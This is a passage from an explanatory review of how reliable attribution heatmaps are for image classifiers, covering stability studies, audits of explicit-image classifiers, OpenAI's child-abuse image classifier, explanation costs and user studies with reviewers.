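Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested networks that predict how authentic people find a picture. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated. They froze six existing networks and trained only a small final part on top of each, ten times per network with different random seeds and data splits.

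Grad-CAM maps mostly agreed across the ten versions of each network design. For four of the six designs, the average correlation between versions was 0.99. High agreement was to be expected, because Grad-CAM uses feature maps that were frozen, and so identical, in every version. Even so, the other two designs averaged only 0.78 and 0.85.

Models can agree closely in their predictions but much less in their attribution maps. The predictions of the ten versions of DenseNet161, the network at 0.78, had a correlation of 0.90, close to the 0.93 for Barlow Twins, another of the networks. But the top 5% of pixels in the DenseNet161 maps had an average overlap of only 0.41, compared with 0.77 for Barlow Twins.

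Attribution maps agreed much less between models of different designs. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predicted people's ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, but Grad-CAM maps from different designs were only weakly to moderately similar. When the maps were made by masking small squares of pixels, their correlation was close to zero for every pair of models except the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

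The maps may be faithful even though they differ between networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that the two VGG networks predicted authenticity mainly by tracking picture quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely followed. After the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' predictions kept a modest one (0.15 to 0.24). The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also looked different from the rest, as faithful maps should when networks use different information. The disagreement among the other four is harder to interpret. They may rely on different cues, or, as the researchers suggest, the masking results may be too noisy to correlate.

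An attribution map from one network can't establish what makes a picture look authentic. For the same reason, a map from a vendor's demonstration model is poor evidence about a platform's own classifier, even if the two models are equally accurate.

### Why a validation expires

If an engineer tests Grad-CAM with planted watermarks and deletion curves and finds that it works well on version 1 of a classifier, it may not work as well on version 2. If only the final layer has changed, the results from the frozen networks give her some reason to expect similar maps, though the DenseNet161 result is a reason not to assume it. If the whole network has changed, she has little basis for predicting whether the maps will be similar. Even fine-tuning, in which an already trained network continues training on new data, may be enough to change them. Arun and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet weights on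 X-rays, and their maps still differed between runs.

Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer digits to make the network smaller and faster. It can change the evidence a classifier uses without visibly changing its decisions. In an invented example, the logo affects the raw score through two routes with weights 0.54 and −0.46, for a total effect of 0.08. Rounded to one decimal place, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out. A change of 0.08 moves hardly any uploads across the threshold, but the logo no longer affects the score, so a faithful map should stop marking it. Real quantisation usually has much finer steps. Neither Arun and colleagues nor Re Depaolini and Hasson quantised their networks, so their results don't show how large the effect would be in practice.

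Many quantised networks also round their intermediate values. A rounding step is flat between its jumps, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere and gradient methods get no useful signal from it. An engineer could compute the attribution map on the original, unrounded network instead, but that map would explain a different classifier from the one the service runs.

A validation can also become outdated when the uploads change, even if the classifier stays the same. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that for two of their six networks, Grad-CAM maps agreed better across retrained versions on pictures that people found more authentic (correlations of 0.31 and 0.25). These correlations are weak, but they mean that average stability depends partly on which pictures people upload. New uploads can also undermine a method's assumptions. If more people upload night scenes, a black baseline hides more of the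 content. LIME's linear formula may also fit the new pictures less well. In the authenticity study, it already explained only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, depending on the network. A service can track that figure on new uploads without labels.

After each update, a smaller check would catch many problems with less work than repeating the whole validation. The engineer could keep 500 pictures, each with one copy that hides the logo and another that hides the torso, and run all 1,500 through both versions of the classifier. If hiding the logo or torso affects the two versions differently, their attribution maps should differ accordingly. The engineer should add new uploads from time to time, or the set will gradually stop resembling what the service receives.

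### What it costs to make maps steadier

The easiest remedy is to average maps over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does. This reduces noise in a single network's map, but it can't make two networks use the same evidence, and SmoothGrad was the least repeatable method in the X-ray study.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the classifier instead. They start with a model that has a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $H$ is a smooth curve. If the picture changes from $x$ to $x'$, the change in the gradient map $\phi$ has an upper limit:

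$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \max|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

$H''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, so a classifier with gentler bends and smaller weights has steadier gradients. The limit applies to the gradient's actual values, but a heatmap shows them rescaled. In the two-cue classifier, moving from $s = 0.98$, $w = 0.99$ to $s = 0.99$, $w = 0.98$ leaves the score at 0.9998, lowers the logo's slope from 0.02 to 0.01 and raises the skin's from 0.01 to 0.02. These changes are small, but they move the heatmap's brightest colour from the logo to the skin.

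To make networks less sensitive, Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. They then added a step that blurs the network's early feature maps. The instability figures below are for the plain gradient and compare the change in the attribution map with the change in the network's raw scores, with lower figures being better.

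| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

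Maps from the smoothed networks changed least when the researchers added noise to the images. On the measure in the table, however, ordinary training did best on all three datasets, and smoothing only partly reversed the decline caused by adversarial training. The measure may be slightly biased against adversarial training, which keeps the raw scores steady and so makes any change in the map look larger by comparison.

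The loss of accuracy is a more serious objection. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 33.4%. No moderation service would accept that for tidier heatmaps. Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students how much they trusted each classification after seeing its map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the smoothed one, even though the smoothed network makes about twice as many mistakes on CIFAR-10, the source of half the pictures.

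Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in another sense. They keep only the patches that a map ranks in the top quarter and blank out the rest. They then restore a few patches at random and count how often the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, the network recognised a sea turtle from LIME's patches alone, but restoring three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". The test needs no change to the classifier, and 185 random samples are enough to estimate how often the prediction stays the same to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

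LIME and SHAP did better than the gradient methods on this test with vision networks, but LIME came last in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark. Both results can be right because one test measures whether the chosen patches are enough to preserve the prediction, and the other measures whether the attribution map stays the same.

An older method guarantees this kind of stability by averaging the classifier's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the picture. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. If each copy keeps a quarter of the patches, the guarantee covers at most two restored patches out of 196, and accuracy drops. Jin and colleagues found that milder masking, which keeps at least half of the patches on average, preserved accuracy much better and often still improved stability.

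People can deliberately alter an attribution map without changing the prediction, which is one reason to want a guarantee for individual pixels of the map. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) offers one. Its method makes 100 noisy copies of the picture, computes a map for each and marks the pixels with the highest values, for instance the top 30%. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel falls in the top group in clearly more than 75% of the copies, and as unimportant if it falls outside that group equally often. It leaves all other pixels undecided.

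The guarantee holds as long as the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau = 0.75$ is the required share of copies and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing about 650 of them by a single brightness level out of 255 uses up the whole allowance. Recompression and filters change far more than that, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

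The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the map the method would normally draw. For pixel-level Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, almost every pixel stayed undecided. LRP did much better, as did RISE, which covers random parts of the picture. At 20 to 300 steps per map, certifying Integrated Gradients for one upload would take 2,000 to 30,000 forward and backward passes and leave nearly the whole map grey.

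### A map that never changes

The program mentioned earlier ignores the classifier and paints the middle of every picture red, so every upload gets the same heatmap. It would score a perfect 1 in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, where Grad-CAM gets 0.722 on ImageNet. Every pixel would pass Anani and colleagues' certification, and retraining the classifier would not change the heatmap. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their scores measure consistency and not faithfulness.

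Real methods can behave in nearly the same way. When Anani and colleagues computed the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation at the last layer of ResNet-18, both methods produced almost the same grid pattern every time. Their certification rates were among the highest in the study, but on grids of four photographs they identified the right photograph no more often than chance. A deletion test alone would still have made both methods look faithful, because removing the pixels they marked steeply lowered the network's confidence. This drop probably occurred because the grid pattern itself disrupted the picture.

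A map that is the same for every image can look medically sensible. Arun and colleagues averaged all the pneumothorax outlines in their training and validation data and used the result as the map for every test X-ray. Of the eight attribution methods they tested, only XRAI located the disease significantly better than this average map, and four did significantly worse.

A stability score therefore needs a companion test in which the map has to change. The engineer could use pairs of pictures to which the classifier gives the same score for different reasons, such as a swimmer without the logo and the logo without a swimmer. Removing each cue first would confirm that the classifier uses it. A method that always returns the same map would fail on every pair. Even an ideal method would be somewhat unstable, because a tiny change to some rejected pictures reverses the right advice to the uploader.

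## Attribution inside image moderation systems

Most of the tests described so far used bird photographs, X-rays or ImageNet images. Some researchers have run attribution methods on classifiers that detect explicit or abusive images, and used the heatmaps to explain the classifiers' errors.

### An audit of explicit-image classifiers

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three classifiers that label pictures NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly meaning sexual). Developers had used such classifiers to filter training data or AI-generated pictures.

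NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network that scores a picture in five categories. The audit counted a picture as NSFW if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. The other two classifiers use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP-classifier feeds the embedding to a small network, trained on about 242,000 samples, which returns one score, also with a threshold of 0.7. CLIP-distance compares the embedding with those of 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts and flags the picture if the embedding is close enough to any of them. CLIP-distance is the safety checker in a widely used version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where it blacks out the pictures it flags.

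The researchers ran all three on photographs of people from two public collections, GCC and MSCOCO, in which annotators had already labeled each person's perceived gender and skin tone. They treated every photograph as harmless, so every flag counted as an error. The table gives the share of photographs flagged.

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
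| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men, while CLIP-distance flagged women and men at nearly the same rate on MSCOCO. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera.

All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often. For CLIP-classifier on GCC, the rates were 8.4% for lighter-skinned people and 1.9% for darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. They also analysed skin tone and gender separately, so part of the gap could come from different shares of women in the two groups.

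Some of the results published by Leu and colleagues are inconsistent. In their table of results by age, children have the highest error rate under NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance, but the text names NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier. In a control set of 11,685 pictures without people, NSFW-CNN flagged 10, which is 0.086%, not the printed 0.397%. The paper describes NSFW-CNN's error rate on MSCOCO as similar to the control rate, but it is about five times the corrected rate.

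The assumption that every picture was harmless is also slightly doubtful, since the researchers mention that some had "a more sexually explicit tone". The audit couldn't measure how many explicit pictures the classifiers miss, because Leu and colleagues had no reliable collection of such pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading one.

### What the audit's heatmaps can support

The audit's error rates don't depend on heatmaps, but its explanation of the errors does. Leu and colleagues used Grad-CAM on NSFW-CNN and the masking method RISE on the two CLIP models. They concluded that all three classifiers tended to rely on women's faces, and that a woman's face was a stronger signal than a man's bare torso. In one picture, the map marked a woman's face although a man beside her was showing much more skin.

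They assumed the maps were faithful and reported no test of this. RISE measures real changes in the score, but in the DiFull test it also credited regions that could not have affected it.

The attribution method may simply tend to mark faces in any photograph. Going by the rates above, CLIP-classifier flagged roughly 750 pictures of women in GCC and 47 of men, so nearly every face in a flagged picture was a woman's, and a method with that tendency would have produced much the same maps. One check would be to compute maps for the four-fifths of women's pictures that the classifier did not flag. A better check would be to blur the faces, rerun the classifier, and compare the effect with that of blurring an equally large area elsewhere.

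In the audit's images of people eating, the NSFW-CNN maps centred on the mouth and face, and the CLIP-distance maps on the food. Leu and colleagues inferred that the two models react to different things, but they used Grad-CAM for the first set of maps and RISE for the second, so the difference may come from the methods. RISE needs only a model's scores, so they could have removed this doubt by running it on all three classifiers.

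The finding about food is firmer. CLIP-distance flagged some pictures that showed only food, such as sausages and donuts, and neither of the other classifiers flagged those. A woman's face can't be the reason, since no one is in these pictures. The narrower claim that CLIP-distance reacts to the hole in the donut is based on the heatmaps, but editing the picture to fill in the hole would test it.

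### Heatmaps as censor bars

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, wanted to use heatmaps to hide only the disturbing part of a picture. Moderators and police investigators look at such pictures for much of their working day. This would reduce their exposure while still letting them examine the faces and the location.

Bethany and colleagues trained their own three classifiers, one each for sexually explicit, cyberbullying and self-harm pictures. They painted white over the pixels an attribution method marked and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. They covered the top 20% of pixels for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, but every region identified by LIME, which came to about two-thirds of the picture.

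| Pictures | Answers changed, Grad-CAM | Answers changed, Integrated Gradients | Answers changed, LIME | Area covered, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 43% | 32% | 100% | 65% |
| Cyberbullying | 79% | 29% | 100% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 65% | 41% | 100% | 72% |

All three attribution methods were judged unsuitable. Integrated Gradients marked sparse pixels, LIME marked scattered regions that included much of the harmless content, and Grad-CAM hid too much of some images and missed unsafe parts of others.

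Counting changed answers is a crude removal test, so this study did examine faithfulness to some extent. However, the published comparison has no random ranking as a baseline. LIME's 100% may mean only that a classifier changes its answer when two-thirds of a picture is white. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients covered equal areas, but a solid white block and scattered white dots affect a network differently.

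A faithful attribution map can also be a poor guide to which parts of an image to censor. If a classifier recognised explicit pictures by a website's logo, censoring the region a faithful map highlights would hide the logo and leave the naked person visible, yet the classifier's answer would change as Bethany and colleagues hoped. Similarly, a map that misses one of two unsafe regions may be faithful if the classifier used only the other. Bethany and colleagues' results are good evidence that these maps are poor guides for censoring images, but much weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the classifiers.

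Researchers have also applied SHAP to classifiers for image spam, which is advertising text saved as a picture so that text filters can't read it. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's output and its baseline output by construction, so a correct sum is no evidence that the letters SHAP highlights affected the classification. Testing that would require erasing those letters and rerunning the classifier.

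None of this work tests a platform's own classifier on its live uploads. Leu and colleagues used publicly available models, and Bethany and colleagues computed their maps on networks they had trained themselves.

### Rules that don't fit into a region

Unlike the species in a bird photograph, a moderation label depends on a written policy. NSFW-CNN, for example, has separate categories for "sexy" and "porn". One service might act only on "porn" while a stricter one acts on both. If the stricter service hid a picture because of its "sexy" score, a Grad-CAM map for the "porn" score wouldn't explain that decision.

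Policies also combine conditions. Suppose a service allows pictures of guns but not offers to sell them, and that an invented classifier has learned this rule as

$$f(g,p) = g\,p$$

where $g$ is the strength of the evidence for a gun and $p$ that for a price tag, each from 0 to 1. A picture with both scores 1. Removing either one takes the score to 0, so single removal gives each an attribution of 1, and SHAP gives each 0.5. Both maps colour the price tag as strongly as the gun. A reviewer who saw a bright red price tag might think that the classifier had malfunctioned, when it had applied the rule correctly.

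Labelling a picture as child sexual abuse similarly depends on the person's age as well as on sexual content. Bethany and colleagues note that age estimation techniques use facial features and body proportions, so the evidence can extend over most of a person. They also expect their region-based method to fail on hateful memes, where the offence comes from the combination of a picture and the words printed over it.

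A classifier's decision sometimes depends on what is missing from an image. If a policy permits nudity in paintings, for example, a classifier trained on it could flag a nude photograph partly because it has no brushstrokes or frame, and a heatmap has no obvious place to mark the missing frame. The same difficulty arose in the watermark tests, where methods failed to highlight the empty corner.

### Pictures that researchers can't share

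Researchers validate attribution methods on image collections that others can download and check. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries. Bethany and colleagues left CSAM out of their study because the data isn't available to researchers.

An outside researcher therefore can't repeat a deletion test on such pictures or look at the heatmaps. LIME and SHAP add to the problem because they would generate thousands of altered copies of each image they explained. This work could happen only where the law permits someone to hold the originals, and only numerical results could be shared outside.

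An organisation with lawful access to abuse images could still usefully publish the area under the deletion curve for each attribution method and for random pixel rankings, using several ways of filling in deleted pixels. Outsiders would have to trust the organisation's software, but they could test it on legal images. A good result on legal images wouldn't show that a method is faithful on abuse images, since the rankings of methods can change between datasets.

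### When the vendor returns only a score

A service that rents its classifier can use only attribution methods that need just the classifier's scores, and the form of those scores affects the attribution maps.

A vendor's output may hide some changes in the score from the customer. Suppose the vendor returns "likely" for any score of 0.80 or more and "possible" for scores between 0.50 and 0.80. The beach photograph scores 0.91. Hiding the torso lowers the score to 0.81, and hiding the logo lowers it to 0.79. These effects, 0.10 and 0.12, are nearly equal, but the customer sees the label change only when the logo is hidden. A map made from the labels would therefore assign all the importance to the logo. Rounding causes a milder version of the problem. If fifty patches together account for a score of 0.91, each contributes about 0.02 on average, which is usually too small to change a score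 rounded to one decimal place.

The customer may also not know what image the classifier receives. Leu and colleagues shrank every picture to 299 by 299 pixels for NSFW-CNN and to 224 by 224 for the CLIP models. At the smaller size, a logo 60 pixels wide in the 1,000-pixel beach photograph shrinks to about 13 pixels. If a vendor resizes or recompresses uploads without documenting it, an engineer who covers a small patch can't tell how much of that edit reaches the classifier.

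A vendor can replace its model at any time, perhaps halfway through the 5,000 calls of a SHAP computation, and the finished map would then describe a mixture of two classifiers. The engineer can guard against this by submitting the unaltered picture at the start, in the middle and at the end. If its score changes, she should discard the map. (If the vendor's scores vary slightly from call to call anyway, she needs to measure that variation first.)

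She could train a substitute to imitate the vendor's scores and compute gradients on that, but the maps would explain the substitute. They could differ from maps of the vendor's model even if the scores matched closely, as happened with the networks that predicted authenticity almost equally well but had quite different maps.

### Explaining the score and explaining the ban

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 users. The bans came from similarity matching, which compares an upload with stored material, and from a faulty review step. Even a faithful heatmap of a classifier's score could not have explained them, because the errors happened elsewhere in the pipeline.

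Explaining a classifier's score is not enough to explain a moderation decision, because the score may have played only a small part, or no part, in what the service did. The table lists questions a banned user might have and the records that would answer them.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did my picture match a known one? | The matching entry, the measured similarity and the cut-off |
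| Why did the classifier score it so high? | A tested attribution map, or edited copies with their scores |
| Why did that score lead to action? | The threshold and the rule in force that day |
| Did a person check it? | The reviewer's recorded decision and what the reviewer saw |
| Why a ban and not a warning? | The penalty rule and the account's history |

Only the second row relates to attribution. For a similarity match, an engineer could map the regions where the two pictures agree, which might help a reviewer notice that they share only a background. Such a map would explain the match, not a classifier, and it would not help if the match was correct and the mistake happened during review.

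The penalty in the last row can depend on facts that are not in the image. For example, OpenAI now warns people who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI said it would remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations could lead to longer restrictions or loss of the account. Two users who do the same thing could therefore receive different penalties if one of them has past violations.

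Showing a heatmap next to a ban may lead users to think that the marked region caused the ban. Even if the heatmap accurately shows which region drove the classifier's score, that belief is wrong when the account already had two violations or the upload matched a database entry before any classifier ran.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find abuse images that nobody has identified before. In April 2026 they called for model cards in child safety. A model card documents a model's training data, performance and weaknesses.

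OpenAI released a classifier of this kind on 16 November 2026, with a model card and an announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, helped to train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier returns risk scores that help reviewers decide which pictures to look at first (Business Standard, *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*), and a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated.

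OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. It also said a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. That figure follows from the other two, so it isn't separate evidence. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 with 300 abusive, raising the abusive share from 30% to 58%.

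UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* instead reports that the classifier *falsely* flags 48% fewer images. In the example, that would leave 364 false flags, and 45% of flagged images would be abusive, only one and a half times the old share. The two versions agree only if nearly all the old tool's flags were false, so the wording in Newsroom America and Business Standard is more likely to be right.

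Three early partners also reported results, each using a different measure. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules and reviewers as well as the classifier, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

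Rodriguez and colleagues report that, according to the model card, the main signal also caught only about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing this result and say it should now investigate the cause. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

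The gap resembles Leu and colleagues' finding that explicit-image classifiers wrongly flagged darker-skinned people less often. Classifiers that give lower scores to pictures of people with darker skin would raise fewer false alarms and miss more abuse, which would account for both results. But the results come from different classifiers with different tasks, and a racial tag does not measure skin tone, so the resemblance is only a reason to investigate further.

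A comparison of detection rates revealed this gap without heatmaps, and it isn't clear that heatmaps would help much in explaining it. A faithful heatmap of a missed picture could show which parts raised the score and which lowered it, but not why similar parts raise the score less in pictures of Black children. The cause might be the training data, the image quality or the way people assigned the tags.

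The coverage describes the classifier's outputs as scores and signals. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on architecture, training data, demographic performance, partner testing, intended uses and known limitations, among others, but none of the section headings mentions attribution or heatmaps. The classifier could still include some form of attribution, since headings don't fully describe a product.

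According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before it can be approved to use the classifier. ROOST's free tool, Coop, does both and also supports perceptual hash matching and a classifier service from Google. Images may therefore reach a reviewer's queue by several routes, and the reviewer would need to know which route an image took to interpret a heatmap of it.

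### What a day of explanations would cost

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and its classifier flags 0.5% of them, or 50,000. If an attribution method needs 1,000 model calls to explain each flagged image, the explanations add 50 million calls, five times the 10 million needed to classify the uploads. Other methods would add very different amounts of computation.

| What the platform computes for each flagged upload | Calls per upload | Extra calls a day | Share of the ordinary 10 million |
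|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a partial backward pass | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| Two edited copies | 2 | 100,000 | 1% |
| A deletion curve in steps of 5% | 21 | 1.05 million | 10.5% |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100, each with a backward pass | 5 million | 50% |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 | 50 million | 500% |
| SHAP, 100 orderings of 50 patches | About 5,000 | 250 million | 2,500% |

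The burden of 50 million calls a day depends on who runs the classifier. If the platform owns it and each call takes 5 milliseconds of processor time, the calls take about 69 processor-hours, which three processors could complete in a day. If the platform rents the classifier at, say, a dollar per thousand calls, the same explanations cost $50,000 a day. Renting also rules out Grad-CAM, the method in the table that needs the least computation.

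The platform could generate explanations only when users appeal. If users appealed 2% of flags, it would have 1,000 pictures to explain, and LIME would need 1 million calls instead of 50 million. A more precise classifier would also reduce the number of calls. If it flagged 48% fewer pictures, explaining every flag would take 26 million calls.

None of these budgets covers the explicit pictures that the classifier missed among the other 9.95 million uploads. Explaining all 9.95 million with LIME would take almost 10 billion classifier calls a day, so a platform would have to sample them and have people label the sample.

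### Changing one thing and resubmitting

Anyone who can submit pictures to a classifier can change one element, submit the picture again and compare the two scores. The Guardian tested commercial classifiers this way in 2023. In one test, Microsoft's classifier gave a far higher "raciness" score to a photograph of a reporter wearing a bra than to one of the same reporter bare-chested.

The bra covered some of his skin, so the score can't have risen simply because more skin was showing. The classifier evidently responded to the garment, or to something that changed along with it. A heatmap would have been less informative, because it might well have marked the chest in both photographs without showing whether the classifier was responding to skin or fabric.

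To test for a suspected shortcut, the engineer from the beach example could take 500 harmless uploads and make two copies of each, one with the website's logo pasted into the corner and one with a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. Suppose, with invented results, that the classifier flags 10 originals, 12 sticker copies and 85 logo copies. Covering the corner evidently makes little difference, but the logo adds about 73 flags that the sticker doesn't. The experiment takes 1,500 calls, as many as one and a half of the LIME maps in the table above, and it works on a rented classifier.

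The sticker guards against the filler problem that affects the removal tests. Without it, the engineer couldn't rule out that the classifier flags any image with a pasted rectangle. A reporter who poses for two photographs has a different problem, because his posture and the light may change along with his clothes. Taking several photographs in each outfit would show how much the score varies when the clothes stay the same.

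A heatmap may still help researchers choose which edit to try. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, the maps pointed to women's faces, and a set of pictures with blurred faces could have shown whether the classifier relied on them. For child abuse images, only an organisation that may lawfully hold the pictures could make the edits, so outside researchers cannot run this test either.

Sending an edited image to a vendor's classifier tests the classifier, not the platform that uses it. A tester could instead upload the original and edited images to the platform and see which one stays up. This would test matching, thresholds, rules and reviewers together. But if the platform removed only the image with the logo, the tester wouldn't know whether the classifier had reacted to the logo, a separate rule had blocked the website it came from, or two reviewers had disagreed.

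## Whether attributions help reviewers and give users reasons

Three people might look at the heatmap of the beach photograph. The engineer maintains the classifier, the reviewer decides whether the picture stays hidden, and the uploader wants it restored. A heatmap good enough for one can be useless or even harmful to another.

The engineer uses the map to get hunches to test. If it marks ten suspicious corners and nine are harmless, she loses an afternoon pasting logos onto pictures, but she finds the one that is a problem.

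Reviewers have little time for each picture and can't rerun the classifier. They can already see the picture, so an attribution map is worth showing them only if it helps them decide more accurately, more quickly or with less distress.

The uploader needs to know why the service really hid her picture, in a form she can dispute. If the service blames bare skin when it hid the picture because of the logo, she will argue about swimwear and probably lose. Of the three, she needs the most accurate explanation, even though she is least able to check it.

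Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that most explanations in deployed systems served machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Few reached the people the models affected. Since then, language models that can write a reason for any decision have made explanations for reviewers and users much easier to produce.

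### Learning how a classifier behaves

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn to predict what a classifier will do, a task close to the engineer's problem. In each of three rounds, participants looked at five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some groups also saw heatmaps while learning, but nobody saw them while predicting, since a map might give the answer away. A control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which a program computed without using the classifier.

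The study recruited 1,150 people online. After screening, about 240 remained for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families, chosen because shape alone doesn't distinguish them. In the third, it confused red foxes with kit foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly in the final round.

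| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Eye-catching regions, classifier ignored | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Across all three rounds combined, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and single removal significantly helped people with the huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, and none of the methods helped with the foxes.

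The husky result is impressive because untrained people learned about a background shortcut from 15 pictures. But this shortcut was visible throughout the pictures, unlike a rare logo.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions the classifier uses but not which features of those regions matter. If the maps for both kinds of fox mark the ears, people still don't know which ear shape indicates which fox. The regions marked for the two classes did look much more alike in the fox task than in the other two, but with only three tasks, this is suggestive at best. The same problem could arise in moderation. If a classifier has separate "sexy" and "porn" categories, the maps could mark the same torso for both, and the engineer would learn little about how the classifier distinguishes them.

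The researchers also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score and found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship. They find this alarming for a field that relies on such scores. A deletion score also depends on how the classifier reacts to the filler, so the result doesn't show that faithful maps are bad for people. But it does mean that a platform can't choose a map for its staff just by picking the method with the best deletion score.

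### Judging whether the classifier is right

A reviewer has to decide whether a particular flag is correct. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay people a similar task. They saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score high. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. A final group saw the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label.

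(The researchers had also tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study. They dropped all three because the maps were too noisy to be useful.)

The classifier classified one third of the pictures correctly and another third incorrectly. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool it. The table gives the average accuracy per person.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet classes | Dog breeds |
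|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent object, classifier ignored | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On everyday classes, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly, so a map with no connection to the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. A map's usefulness to reviewers therefore isn't evidence that it is faithful. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, Extremal Perturbation and the similar pictures made people perform significantly worse.

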